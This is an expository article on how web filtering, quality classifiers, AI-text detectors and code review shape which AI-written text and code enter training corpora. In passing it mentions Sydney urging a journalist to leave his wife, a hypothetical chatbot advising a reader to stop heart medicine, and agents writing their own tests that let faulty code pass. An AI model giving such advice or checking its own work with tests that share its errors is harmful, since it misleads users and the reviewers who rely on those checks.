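Robots.txt files may also exaggerate the difference in access between reputable and misinformation sites, because some servers refuse to send pages to crawlers they recognise. When the researchers gave their own program the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, about 25% of reputable sites and 26% of misinformation sites refused to respond normally. Robots.txt files banned ClaudeBot from 42% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites. Counting both barriers, ClaudeBot could not use at least 42% of the reputable sites and at most about 29% of the misinformation sites. The researchers didn't run this test for Common Crawl's crawler.

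Many newspapers refuse crawlers because they object to companies using their work without payment, not because they want to make training data less accurate. Reputable sites may also have more staff to keep their robots.txt files up to date, and more work they consider worth protecting. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' results show which sites refuse permission, but they didn't examine any training corpus, so they couldn't measure how much text developers lose.

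Licensing deals can restore some of it, as when OpenAI agreed in 2023 to license part of the Associated Press's archive. But a private deal gives the text only to the company that signs it, not to developers who rely on Common Crawl. If the companies that can afford such deals buy mainly from large publishers, even their corpora will lack small local newspapers that ban crawlers, while any developer can still collect misinformation sites that allow them.

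## What quality filters keep

Developers use filters to decide which crawled pages enter the corpus. The most common filters apply hand-written rules about a page's form, measure how predictable its wording is, or use a quality classifier to compare the page with examples of good text. All three respond to style, and chatbots write in a fairly recognisable style, so the filters may favour or exclude AI-written text even though developers didn't design them to.

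### Rules about form

C4, an early web corpus, excludes lines without final punctuation, lines that mention JavaScript or cookie policies, and whole pages that contain a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of computer code. Penedo and colleagues tested such rules on a 2019 crawl. The punctuation rule improved their models most, but it removed about 30% of the text.

To find less wasteful rules, the researchers calculated more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, for a better and a worse version of one old web crawl. They chose 16 thresholds that separated the two versions, trained models on text filtered with each, and kept three as rules.

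| FineWeb drops a page if | Share of text removed |
|---|---|
| 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| At least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% |
| At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% |

Together, the rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. A chatbot's answer in ordinary paragraphs passes them easily because it has full sentences and no repeated lines. A forum thread of one-line replies or a chatbot's answer in short bullet points might fail the third rule.

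IBM's researchers added a rule about readability when they cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, describe the formula they used, in which a lower score means easier reading:

(words + words of three letters or fewer) / sentences

"Water the plant less often" and "Water the plant more often" give opposite advice, but both score 6 because each is one sentence of five words, one of them short. They have the same length and punctuation, so FineWeb's three rules also treat them the same. If two pages differ only in which of these sentences they contain, each of these rules will keep both or drop both.

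### Predictable wording

A perplexity filter keeps pages whose wording a small language model finds easy to predict. If the model gives the words of a page the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the page's perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

The corpus CC-100 contains only pages that had a low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, meaning that the model predicted their words well. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The model considers at most five words at a time, so the filter favours pages that sound like Wikipedia from one phrase to the next.

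Developers can also combine perplexity with a classifier. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this in *GAPERON* for the French part of a French and English corpus. They kept pages with the most predictable wording if the classifier rated them medium or high, kept moderately predictable pages only if it rated them high, and discarded the least predictable pages whatever their rating.

A model that processes only five words at a time has little information about whether overwatering or poor soil causes yellow leaves. It assigns a higher probability to whichever phrase better fits the word sequences in its training data. A false claim in familiar words can therefore pass the filter more easily than a true one in unusual words.

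Perplexity filters favour predictable text, so whether they keep AI-written text depends on how the model picks its words. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on a mixture of human-written text and its own output. When GPT-2 chose only among its 50 most probable tokens at each step, its later output became more predictable to a version trained on human text. When it could choose any token, its later output became less predictable and often incoherent. A perplexity filter would tend to keep the first kind of text and remove the second.

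### Where classifiers get their idea of quality

Training a quality classifier takes far more examples than people can easily label, so developers often have a language model choose or write them.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Llama was instructed to award points for relevance to school subjects, coherent organisation, clear style and reasoning that is easy to follow, but not for correctness. It might still have marked down errors it noticed, but a clear, well-organised and wrong explanation of yellow leaves could earn full marks under these instructions.

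The developers then trained a smaller model to imitate Llama's scores, using 410,000 of them, and FineWeb-Edu includes only pages that this model scored at 3 or more. On the other 50,000 pages, its choices matched Llama's fairly well, with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of chosen pages that are suitable with the share of all suitable pages that the model finds. The developers treated Llama's scores as the right answers, so this figure measures agreement with Llama.

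Other developers use model-written text as their standard of quality. The table covers the two classifiers used to build GneissWeb, one of which came from the DCLM corpus.

| Classifier | Examples of good text | Examples of ordinary or poor text |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written by models, and high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five | General web pages |
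| GneissWeb's own | 190,000 textbook passages, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by the model Mixtral, and 10,000 web pages that a larger Mixtral model scored at 4 or 5 | 200,000 web pages that the larger Mixtral model scored at 2 or less |

Mixtral wrote 95% of the good examples for GneissWeb's own classifier, and all the poor examples came from the web. The classifier can therefore learn to favour any habit of Mixtral's prose that poor web pages lack, even if it has nothing to do with quality. It may partly be detecting AI text and scoring it higher. Emami Gohari and colleagues combined it with DCLM's classifier and several other filters, which may weaken any such effect.

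*MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of language models for phones and other small devices, combines several of these sources. Its good examples include pages that a language model scored above 4, OpenHermes, Explain Like I'm Five, textbook-style passages written by a model, and real educational materials.

DCLM's classifier favours pages that resemble explanations Reddit users voted for, so Reddit votes indirectly influence what it keeps, as they did with GPT-3's classifier. This fits the memetic view's prediction that filters pass on the traits of popular text. It could also fit the curation view, if those users vote for correct explanations.

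### The same page in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects a classifier's score. They had the model Qwen 2.5 rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers then scored both versions of every page.

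| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or less to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |

The paper's summary gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give 6% for FineWeb-Edu and the higher figure for NemoCurator Mixtral. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu's classifier with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

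Six more pages in 100 is a substantial gain because few pages pass this filter. FineWeb-Edu contains about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If 9 in 100 original pages passed, and rewriting got another 6 through without losing any, the rewritten pages would be about 1.7 times as likely to pass. A gardener could gain this advantage by having a chatbot tidy up her page, without adding any facts.

Some of the higher scores may be deserved. Llama's instructions included points for coherence and clear writing, so a rewritten page could deserve a higher score than a muddled original. Nobody checked all 100,000 pages by hand, so Qwen may also have added information or left out advertising.

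Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether the problem began with the classifier or with the model whose scores it was trained on. They asked master's students to score 100 documents using the same instructions, with three students scoring each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the documents came from those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting. An average gap also doesn't prove that Llama gives higher scores to Wikipedia style. If Llama scored every page 0.77 points too high, it would still rank the pages correctly, and developers could compensate by raising the threshold.

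The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence that the filter selects for style, because it compares two versions of the same page. It also shows that transmission and selection favour the same traits, since the filter keeps more of the pages that the rewriting changed.

### When a single model's text does worse

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found a case where AI-written text didn't survive better than human writing, though it should generally do so if filters reward tidy, model-like prose. They collected YouTube comments on about 7,500 videos from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and generated artificial comments on the same videos. In some versions, one model wrote all the comments for a video. In others, up to about 15 models wrote them, with or without instructions to focus on particular topics or tones, such as technical comparisons or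 jokes.

Tripto and colleagues joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens. They removed duplicates, checked readability, applied a perplexity filter and removed documents that were too similar in meaning. Documents made from human comments, or from comments by several models given varied instructions, survived most often. Comments by a single model were less varied, and fewer of the documents made from them survived.

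The two studies can both be right because they filtered text differently. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had classifiers score each page separately, regardless of how many similar pages there were. In the YouTube experiment, a document could be removed because it resembled another one. A model's usual style can therefore help each of its texts pass a classifier, but also make them so similar that some are removed.

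Suppose 9% of human-written pages and 15% of pages in a chatbot's style pass a quality classifier. If a developer then removes pages that are too similar to each other, and this keeps 90% of the remaining human pages and half of the remaining chatbot-style ones, 8.1% of the human pages and 7.5% of the chatbot-style pages survive both steps. The human pages survive slightly more often even though the classifier favoured the chatbot's style. The chatbot's disadvantage in the second step would depend on how common its answers were. A page with its advice on yellow leaves would be more likely to be removed if a thousand other pages gave nearly the same advice.

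The type of text also matters. Tripto and colleagues scored the documents that survived filtering for educational value. Scores were similar and fairly low for all the groups, since YouTube comments seldom resemble textbooks, whoever writes them. A preference for educational style would therefore have been hard to detect. A second classifier put most documents by one or more uninstructed models in its medium band, while human documents were spread more widely across its bands.

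The comparison also favoured the human comments, because the researchers took them from the top-ranked comments on each video and had already removed duplicates, spam and abuse. In addition, many corpus builders compare only wording, not meaning, when they remove duplicates.

### Exam questions in a haystack

Godey and colleagues tested how classifiers rank benchmark questions by mixing 35 of them, each with its solution, into 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen were from MMLU, which covers subjects from anatomy to geography, ten were school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and ten were difficult science questions from GPQA. Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents.

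DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5% of documents. If developers kept only that 5%, these items would become about 20 times as common in the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank the benchmark items highly, but the classifier that Godey and colleagues trained gave them little advantage.

The likely reason is that DCLM's good examples have much the same form as the benchmark items, with a short question, a direct answer and brief reasoning. A chatbot's answer about tomato leaves, posted with the question, has this form too. The experiment didn't test whether such answers would rank as highly.

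This preference also makes the usual evidence that filters work harder to interpret. Developers often choose filters that give the best benchmark scores, and a filter can raise those scores by keeping leaked benchmark questions. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, whose developers used DCLM's classifier, but for only 1% in its predecessor's. Some matches were false alarms, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two corpora also differed in other ways.

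### Removing noise

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, question whether classifiers find text that resembles their good examples at all. An ideal classifier would give a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) measure how common such pages are among the good examples and on the web. A page scores highly if it is much more common among the good examples than on the web, even if it is rare in both.

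Suppose recipes make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while mathematical proofs make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and proofs score 0.01/0.011, or 0.91. A strict filter would keep the proofs and drop the recipes, although recipes are ten times as common in the good examples the filter is meant to match.

The researchers trained small models on web text filtered more and more strictly, using several collections of good examples. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions, but beyond a certain point it usually made the models worse at predicting the good examples. With two of the collections, the strictest filters left models worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

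To explain this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one collection into ten groups by classifier score. Models trained on strictly filtered text got better at predicting the top groups and worse at predicting the bottom ones. The classifier had in effect filtered the good examples too, favouring those least like ordinary web pages. A later version of the paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It adds that training on the filtered web pages can work better than training on the good examples directly.

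The formula also suggests that a classifier's preference for chatbot-like text might weaken if developers retrain it as such text becomes more common on the web. Suppose explanations in a chatbot's style make up 60% of a classifier's good examples and 2% of the web. The classifier would score them 0.60/0.62, or 0.97. If developers retrained it once such explanations made up 30% of the web, the score would drop to 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. If they kept using the old classifier, the score would stay at 0.97.

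### Asking a model about accuracy

Some filters do consider accuracy. Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality using six criteria. The first was factual reliability and the use of credible sources, and the others were clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A page with errors could still get a good rating for its writing if Llama didn't detect them.

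The description suggests that Llama judged the pages without looking anything up. It might catch a claim that the earth is flat, but it is less likely to catch mistakes that language models often make themselves. If chatbots wrongly blame overwatering for most yellow leaves, a related model may well accept that explanation when it rates the page.

The small classifier that learned from Llama's ratings adds its own errors. In a test, it gave a high rating to 77 of the 1,462 pages that Llama had rated low, or about 5%. It also used only the first 512 tokens of each page, so a false claim near the end of a long article could not affect its rating.

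There is some indirect evidence that accuracy correlates with what an educational filter measures. Penedo and colleagues found that filtering FineWeb for educational value raised a model's scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on the science benchmark ARC. The filtered text may have contained more correct facts, or just more passages that resemble an exam.

A small change to the haystack experiment would tell these apart. Researchers could hide each question twice, once with the right solution and once with an equally fluent wrong one, and count how many of each a filter kept. None of these studies measured those two rates.

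### Rude words and polite bad advice

Developers also filter out offensive or explicit text. C4 excludes any page that contained a word from a list of bad words. For the Dolma corpus, developers used both rules and classifiers to find toxic text, and FineWeb's developers blocked a list of adult sites.

Filtering pages by a list of banned words is a poor way to remove harmful text. It would remove a newspaper column that quotes a chatbot's obscene reply to condemn it, but keep a page where a chatbot politely advises a reader to stop taking her heart medicine, because that page contains no banned words. A toxicity classifier can recognise insults that aren't on any list, but it can also miss bad advice given in a calm, friendly tone, which doesn't resemble an insult. Sydney's suggestion that a journalist should leave his wife would probably have passed both filters.

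Quality filters might remove some harmful text as a side effect, but FineWeb-Edu's educational filter seems to remove casual conversation in general, whether or not it is hostile. Penedo and colleagues tested how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu could predict text from different sources. The FineWeb-Edu model's perplexity was 14% to 32% higher than the FineWeb model's on a set of forums known for hostility to women, which suggests that its training data contained less such text. Its perplexity was also about 25% higher on ordinary Reddit posts.

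The loss was much greater for tweets. Perplexity roughly doubled on tweets in a style associated with white Americans and rose by a factor of 2.3 on tweets in African American English. Developers who use such a filter to make a corpus safer would also remove a lot of harmless everyday speech, and dangerous advice written like a textbook could still score highly.

### Filtering out AI-written text

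The published recipes for FineWeb and GneissWeb don't include a test for machine-written pages. Drayson and colleagues tried using such a test to prevent model collapse. They trained a detector on human-written text and the output of 27 language models. It classified 95% of similar test texts correctly, and 86% when the subject areas and the model were new to it.

They didn't simply delete the texts that the detector flagged. They drew a new training set at random, giving each text a weight proportional to

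(1 − q)^b

where q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the text, and b is a number of at least 1 that makes the selection stricter. A text could appear up to ten times in the new set.

The experiment used two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, trained further on Wikipedia text over ten generations. When human and machine-written texts were equally common, models trained on everything got steadily worse, but those trained on the weighted selection didn't, and they even did better than models trained only on the human texts. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen machine-written text is useful. However, the weighted selection contained about three times as many training examples, counting repeats, which may explain part of the difference.

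On the web, a detector would mistakenly remove many human-written pages. Suppose machines wrote 24 of every 100 pages and a detector was right 86% of the time about both kinds. If developers removed every page it flagged, the AI-written share would fall from 24% to about 5%, but they would also remove about 11 of the 76 human-written pages, a third of everything removed. Human writing that happens to resemble a chatbot's would be removed most often.

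The AI-written pages that remained would sound more human than AI-written pages usually do. Suppose that of 100 such pages, 80 read like ordinary chatbot prose and have a q of 0.9, while 20 read more like human writing and have a q of 0.3. With b = 1, the chatbot-like pages have a total weight of 80 × 0.1 = 8 and the human-sounding pages have a total weight of 20 × 0.7 = 14, so the human-sounding share of the AI-written text rises from 20% to 64%. With b = 2, it rises to 92%.

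A detector therefore selects for AI text that doesn't resemble typical AI output. This would include heavily edited pages, pages by newer models that the detector wasn't trained on, and pages whose owners had disguised their origin. It might also include some of the strangest chatbot replies, because a detector trained on ordinary output may not recognise them, though the experiment didn't test this.

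GneissWeb's own quality classifier learned to score pages higher when they resemble Mixtral's textbook passages. A detector used alongside it would penalise pages that sound machine-written. The AI-written pages most likely to pass both would be organised like a textbook but worded more like a person's writing, and they could still contain errors because neither filter would check accuracy.

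## Which AI-written code is merged into public repositories

Mistakes are easier to catch in code than in prose, because many coding mistakes make a program crash or give a visibly wrong answer. If selection favours correct text at any stage on the way to a training corpus, it should do so when developers decide which code to merge.

### From a request to a code corpus

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free program that reminds gardeners to water their plants. She keeps it on the website GitHub in a repository, a set of files with a record of every change. She asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to add a reminder for when the soil's moisture falls below 30%. The agent's code may then go through these steps:

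1. The agent runs the program and tries again if it crashes.
2. The agent or the volunteer saves the change as a commit, an entry in the repository's record. In her own repository, she can add it to the main version directly. To change someone else's project, she opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the change.
3. Automated tests run the code on examples with known answers.
4. A maintainer reads the change, perhaps asks for corrections, and then merges it into the main version or closes the request.
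5. Developers later revise the code, or revert (undo) the change if it causes trouble.
6. The builders of a code corpus copy the files, filter them and remove duplicates.

Each of the first five steps gives someone a chance to remove or fix faulty code. But the volunteer can skip the trial run, the tests and the review in her own repository, and the corpus builders may still copy the code.

### How much public code AI writes

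Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that US contributors published on GitHub. The estimates for five other countries ranged from 24.3% in Germany to 11.7% in China. Among US contributors, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced, so the people who use AI most may also be the least able to spot its mistakes.

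To train their detector, the researchers took functions that people wrote in 2018, had one language model describe each function in English, and had a second model write a new function from the description. The resulting pairs of human and AI code did the same job. This training matters because general detectors can fail badly on code. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), general detectors classified 82% of one repository's code from 2021 as probably AI-written, but only 70% of its code from 2025.

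Newer counts rely on the traces that coding agents leave, such as configuration files or a credit in the commit message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found them in 22% to 29% of about 128,000 projects by February 2026.

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 13,000 projects that began after late August 2025 and found traces of coding agents in at least 72% of them. Agents had helped with more than a fifth of the commits in 42% of the new projects with agent files, compared with 20% of older projects with such files.

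A project with an agent's configuration file may contain mostly human-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for commits by agents. In projects with at least one such commit, agents' share of all commits, excluding those by other bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The March share is far below 30%, partly because many tools leave no trace. GitHub Copilot, for example, left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits. The true share is therefore higher, but the commit record isn't enough to determine by how much.

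### Which pull requests maintainers accept

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests from early 2025 that developers made with Anthropic's agent Claude Code to 567 that the same developers made without it for the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's requests and 91.0% of the others, even though the agent's requests had longer descriptions, with a median of 355 words against 56.

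The share of AI-written pull requests that are merged varies widely with the agent and the sample. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents that has since grown to 932,791 requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) used AIDev to calculate acceptance rates, which ranged from 45% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. In that analysis, maintainers accepted documentation more readily than new features or bug fixes, although automated tests can't check most documentation. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68% for Copilot, but covers only closed requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

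Code quality was rarely a clear reason for rejecting Claude Code requests, though it should be a common one if maintainers select for correctness. Watanabe and colleagues read all 92 rejected requests and found no reason given for 59. Of the 32 with a clear reason, four concerned code quality, such as a poor design or a bug. In 11 cases somebody had solved the problem another way, and in five the developer had opened the request only to run the automated checks.

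*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes two other studies in which faults in the code mattered more. In one, the main reasons for rejection included failing builds or tests, duplicate pull requests, and abandonment by reviewers. In the other, functional failures were the most common problem among rejected requests that had review comments. Maintainers do reject broken code, but a rejection alone is poor evidence that the code was wrong.

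Whether code is merged also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs run faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these attempts, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The same code would probably have very different chances in the two groups, even if agents write better code for some projects than for others.

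Review can also improve code that is then merged. Developers revised 45% of the merged Claude Code pull requests before the merge, compared with about 42% of the human ones, and bug fixes were the most common revision to the agent's code. Such repairs belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, and a researcher who counted only merges and rejections would miss them.

### What happens after the merge

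A merged mistake can still be removed if somebody finds it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They gave each pull request equal weight so that a few huge ones wouldn't dominate. By the end of the study, developers had changed or deleted 34.5% of the human-written lines, 24.1% of the lines written by agents that work under a developer's supervision, and 38.0% of those written by Devin, a more autonomous agent.

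Within the same project, developers were 17% less likely to change an agent's line at any given time than a human-written line that had lasted equally long (hazard ratio 0.83). The difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted every line equally.

Other studies have reached different conclusions, including that human code lasts longer. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab therefore repeated the comparison in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Developers almost never changed supervised agents' code sooner than human code, whichever method the researchers used, but whether they changed Devin's code sooner depended on the method. Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues showed that the bug-fix result depends on how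 one classifies the reasons for each change.

The evidence on reverts is also mixed. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, another agent, the rates were 1.38% for its commits and 1.03% for human commits.

None of this suggests that developers quickly discard agents' code. But survival is weak evidence that code is correct. Developers also change correct code to add features, and a line may last either because it works or because nobody uses it. An error in the watering program, for example, could last all winter because the gardeners aren't watering.

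### Faster writing and less review at one company

Agents can produce code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. In the paper's main estimate, the use of AI itself accounts for a rise of about 1.5 times.

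The number of requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer. The company handled the extra requests mainly with automated reviews.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
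| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that the figures do not capture undiscovered defects, breakdowns or hard-to-maintain code.

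A steady merge rate is also weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Suppose 90 of 100 changes are sound, and reviewers merge 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the faulty ones. They merge 89.5 changes on average, of which 4.5% are faulty. Now suppose only 80 are sound, and hurried reviewers still merge 95% of the sound ones but merge 65% of the faulty ones. They merge 89 changes on average, of which 14.6% are faulty.

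Revert rates would rise only if somebody noticed the faults and undid the changes. They can also stay low because new requests are increasing faster than reverts, as happened at this company.

The company keeps its code private, so none of it would enter a corpus built from public repositories. Public projects show some of the same strain on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

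### Passing the tests and being right

Automated tests take much less effort than review, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If the agent misreads the volunteer's request and writes a program that sends the reminder when moisture is above 30%, a test with dry soil would catch the mistake. But if the agent also writes the test, it may repeat the misreading there, and the faulty program will then pass.

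In a sample of merged pull requests, Watanabe and colleagues found that 18.8% of Claude Code's pull requests added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. Those tests may be useful, but they are a weaker check if they share the code's errors. Suppose 80 of 100 changes are correct, and correct code always passes. If another person's tests catch 14 of the 20 faulty changes, 80 of the 86 that pass are correct, or 93%. If the agent's own tests catch only two, 80 of the 98 that pass are correct, or 82%.

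Even independent tests can miss security flaws, because most check that a program works with ordinary input, while attackers look for input the programmer didn't expect. Mark Vero and colleagues tested both function and security in their 2025 benchmark, BaxBench. They successfully attacked about half of the AI-written programs that had passed the functional tests. Newer models may do better, and people write insecure code too. Rahman and colleagues cite two studies that often found security flaws in AI-generated code, and another that did not find it demonstrably worse than human code.

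Tests don't discourage duplicated code either, since a copy passes the same tests as the original. GitClear, which sells code-analysis software, reported in 2025 that copy-and-pasted code grew from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. AI assistants spread during those years, but the timing alone doesn't prove they caused the rise. If developers later correct one copy of a faulty function, the others may keep the mistake. MinHash can remove near-identical files from a corpus, but it will usually miss a short block repeated in otherwise different files.

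Invented package names are easier to catch. A package is ready-made code that a program downloads and uses, and language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on 576,000 samples of code. On average, invented names made up 5.2% of the package references by commercial models and 21.7% of those by open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found rates of 3.63% to 5.02% in five leading models from 2026, so the best models have improved little. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

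A computer can't install a package that doesn't exist, so anyone who tries to run code that needs one learns of the mistake at once. An invented package name in written instructions can last longer, because people can publish instructions without running them. Attackers can register a name that models often invent and fill the package with harmful code. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that looking up the name no longer helps once somebody has registered it. Developers can ask the model to check its own suggestion, but it may repeat the mistake.

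### Code that needs no merge

The owner of a personal repository can skip all of these checks, and no study cited here measures how much public code has gone through any of them. Replit, an online service for building software, commits AI-written code automatically, so nobody has to approve each change. Khosravani and Mockus found 385,668 of its commits in public repositories by December 2024.

They also found Claude Code's commits in 7,102 repositories, while AIDev lists the agent's pull requests in only 1,915 for the same period. Research based on pull requests therefore misses a lot of the agent's work. Some of the other commits may still have been reviewed, in pull requests that didn't mention the agent.

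The research on survival covers even less. Rahman and colleagues narrowed 116,211 repositories to 215 by requiring pull requests from both agents and humans, a licence, a published release and at least two contributors, among other criteria. Such projects are more likely than most to have tests and attentive maintainers.

Strong selection in a small part of public code has little effect on the overall error rate. If 20% of the AI-written code in a corpus has passed through checks that cut its error rate from 20% to 10%, and the other 80% is unchecked, the overall rate falls only to 18%.

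Corpus builders could run the code themselves, but the best-known public recipes don't include this step. For *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), Anton Lozhkov and colleagues took the main version of public GitHub repositories, which could include both merged and directly committed code, from the source code archive Software Heritage. They left out files with very long lines, too few letters or signs of automatic generation. When they found near-copies, they preferred the file from the repository with more stars (users' bookmarks) and forks (users' copies). They required approval or a merge only for a separate collection of pull requests.

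Hugging Face later derived a smaller corpus, Stack-Edu, from this code. It selected files using classifiers trained on a language model's ratings of how educational files were, much as it had done for web pages. The Olmo developers used Stack-Edu as their source of code. A tidy program with helpful comments could pass both sets of filters even if it contained a wrong formula.

### What selection for correct code needs

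The failed installation of a package that a model invented is a good example of selection for correctness. The check takes seconds. It is independent of the model that wrote the code, because the package index lists what people have registered. It also determines whether the code survives, because the program won't run until somebody replaces the name. If an attacker registers the invented name, the check is no longer independent, because the model's mistake has changed the index.

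Careful human review can be independent, but it takes too long to keep up with the code agents produce. Tests written by the same agent that wrote the code are quick to produce but may repeat its misunderstandings. Even a good test doesn't change what enters a corpus if a volunteer publishes her program after it fails the test.

Corpus builders could meet that last condition by running each project's tests and leaving out code that fails. They would have to install the right packages for millions of projects and run unknown code safely, which would take far more work than measuring line length. They would also have to decide what to do with programs that have no tests, since leaving those out would remove a lot of correct code.

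## Whether traits in the corpus reappear in the next model

Readers, crawlers and filters change which traits are common in a corpus, but this affects a later model only if the model learns those traits. If filters doubled the share of tidy, cheerful gardening pages, the next chatbot might write more tidily, repeat the advice on those pages or treat its users differently. Any one of these could happen without the others.

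### Wording and layout

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared seven corpora, including C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. All seven came from Common Crawl through broadly similar steps, so passages from them look much alike to a person. Mansour and Heckel trained a small transformer to identify which corpus a passage came from. Among C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Between C4 and FineWeb alone, it was right 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied some examples averaged 63%.

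Mansour and Heckel call these recognisable differences fingerprints. To find out what the fingerprints consist of, they changed the passages from C4 and FineWeb and trained a new classifier after each change.

| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy (guessing would give 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original passages | 87% |
| Passages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten sentence by sentence | 83% |
| Passages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten with little formatting | 66% |
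| Original passages without line breaks, list markers and the like | 72% |
| Only the number of times each word occurs | 63% |

Layout, vocabulary and content all help a classifier tell corpora apart, and some layout differences have nothing to do with filtering. DCLM's developers extracted text from web pages with a tool that often puts blank lines between sentences, which helps explain why a classifier could tell DCLM from any other corpus 97% to 99% of the time. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are a better test of filtering, because FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that passed an educational filter. A classifier told those two apart 78% of the time.

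Three public models were each trained on one of the corpora: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu. Mansour and Heckel generated 8,192 passages from each model, starting each passage from a single token. A classifier trained only on the three corpora matched 89.2% of the generated passages to the right corpus, close to its 89.8% accuracy on real passages.

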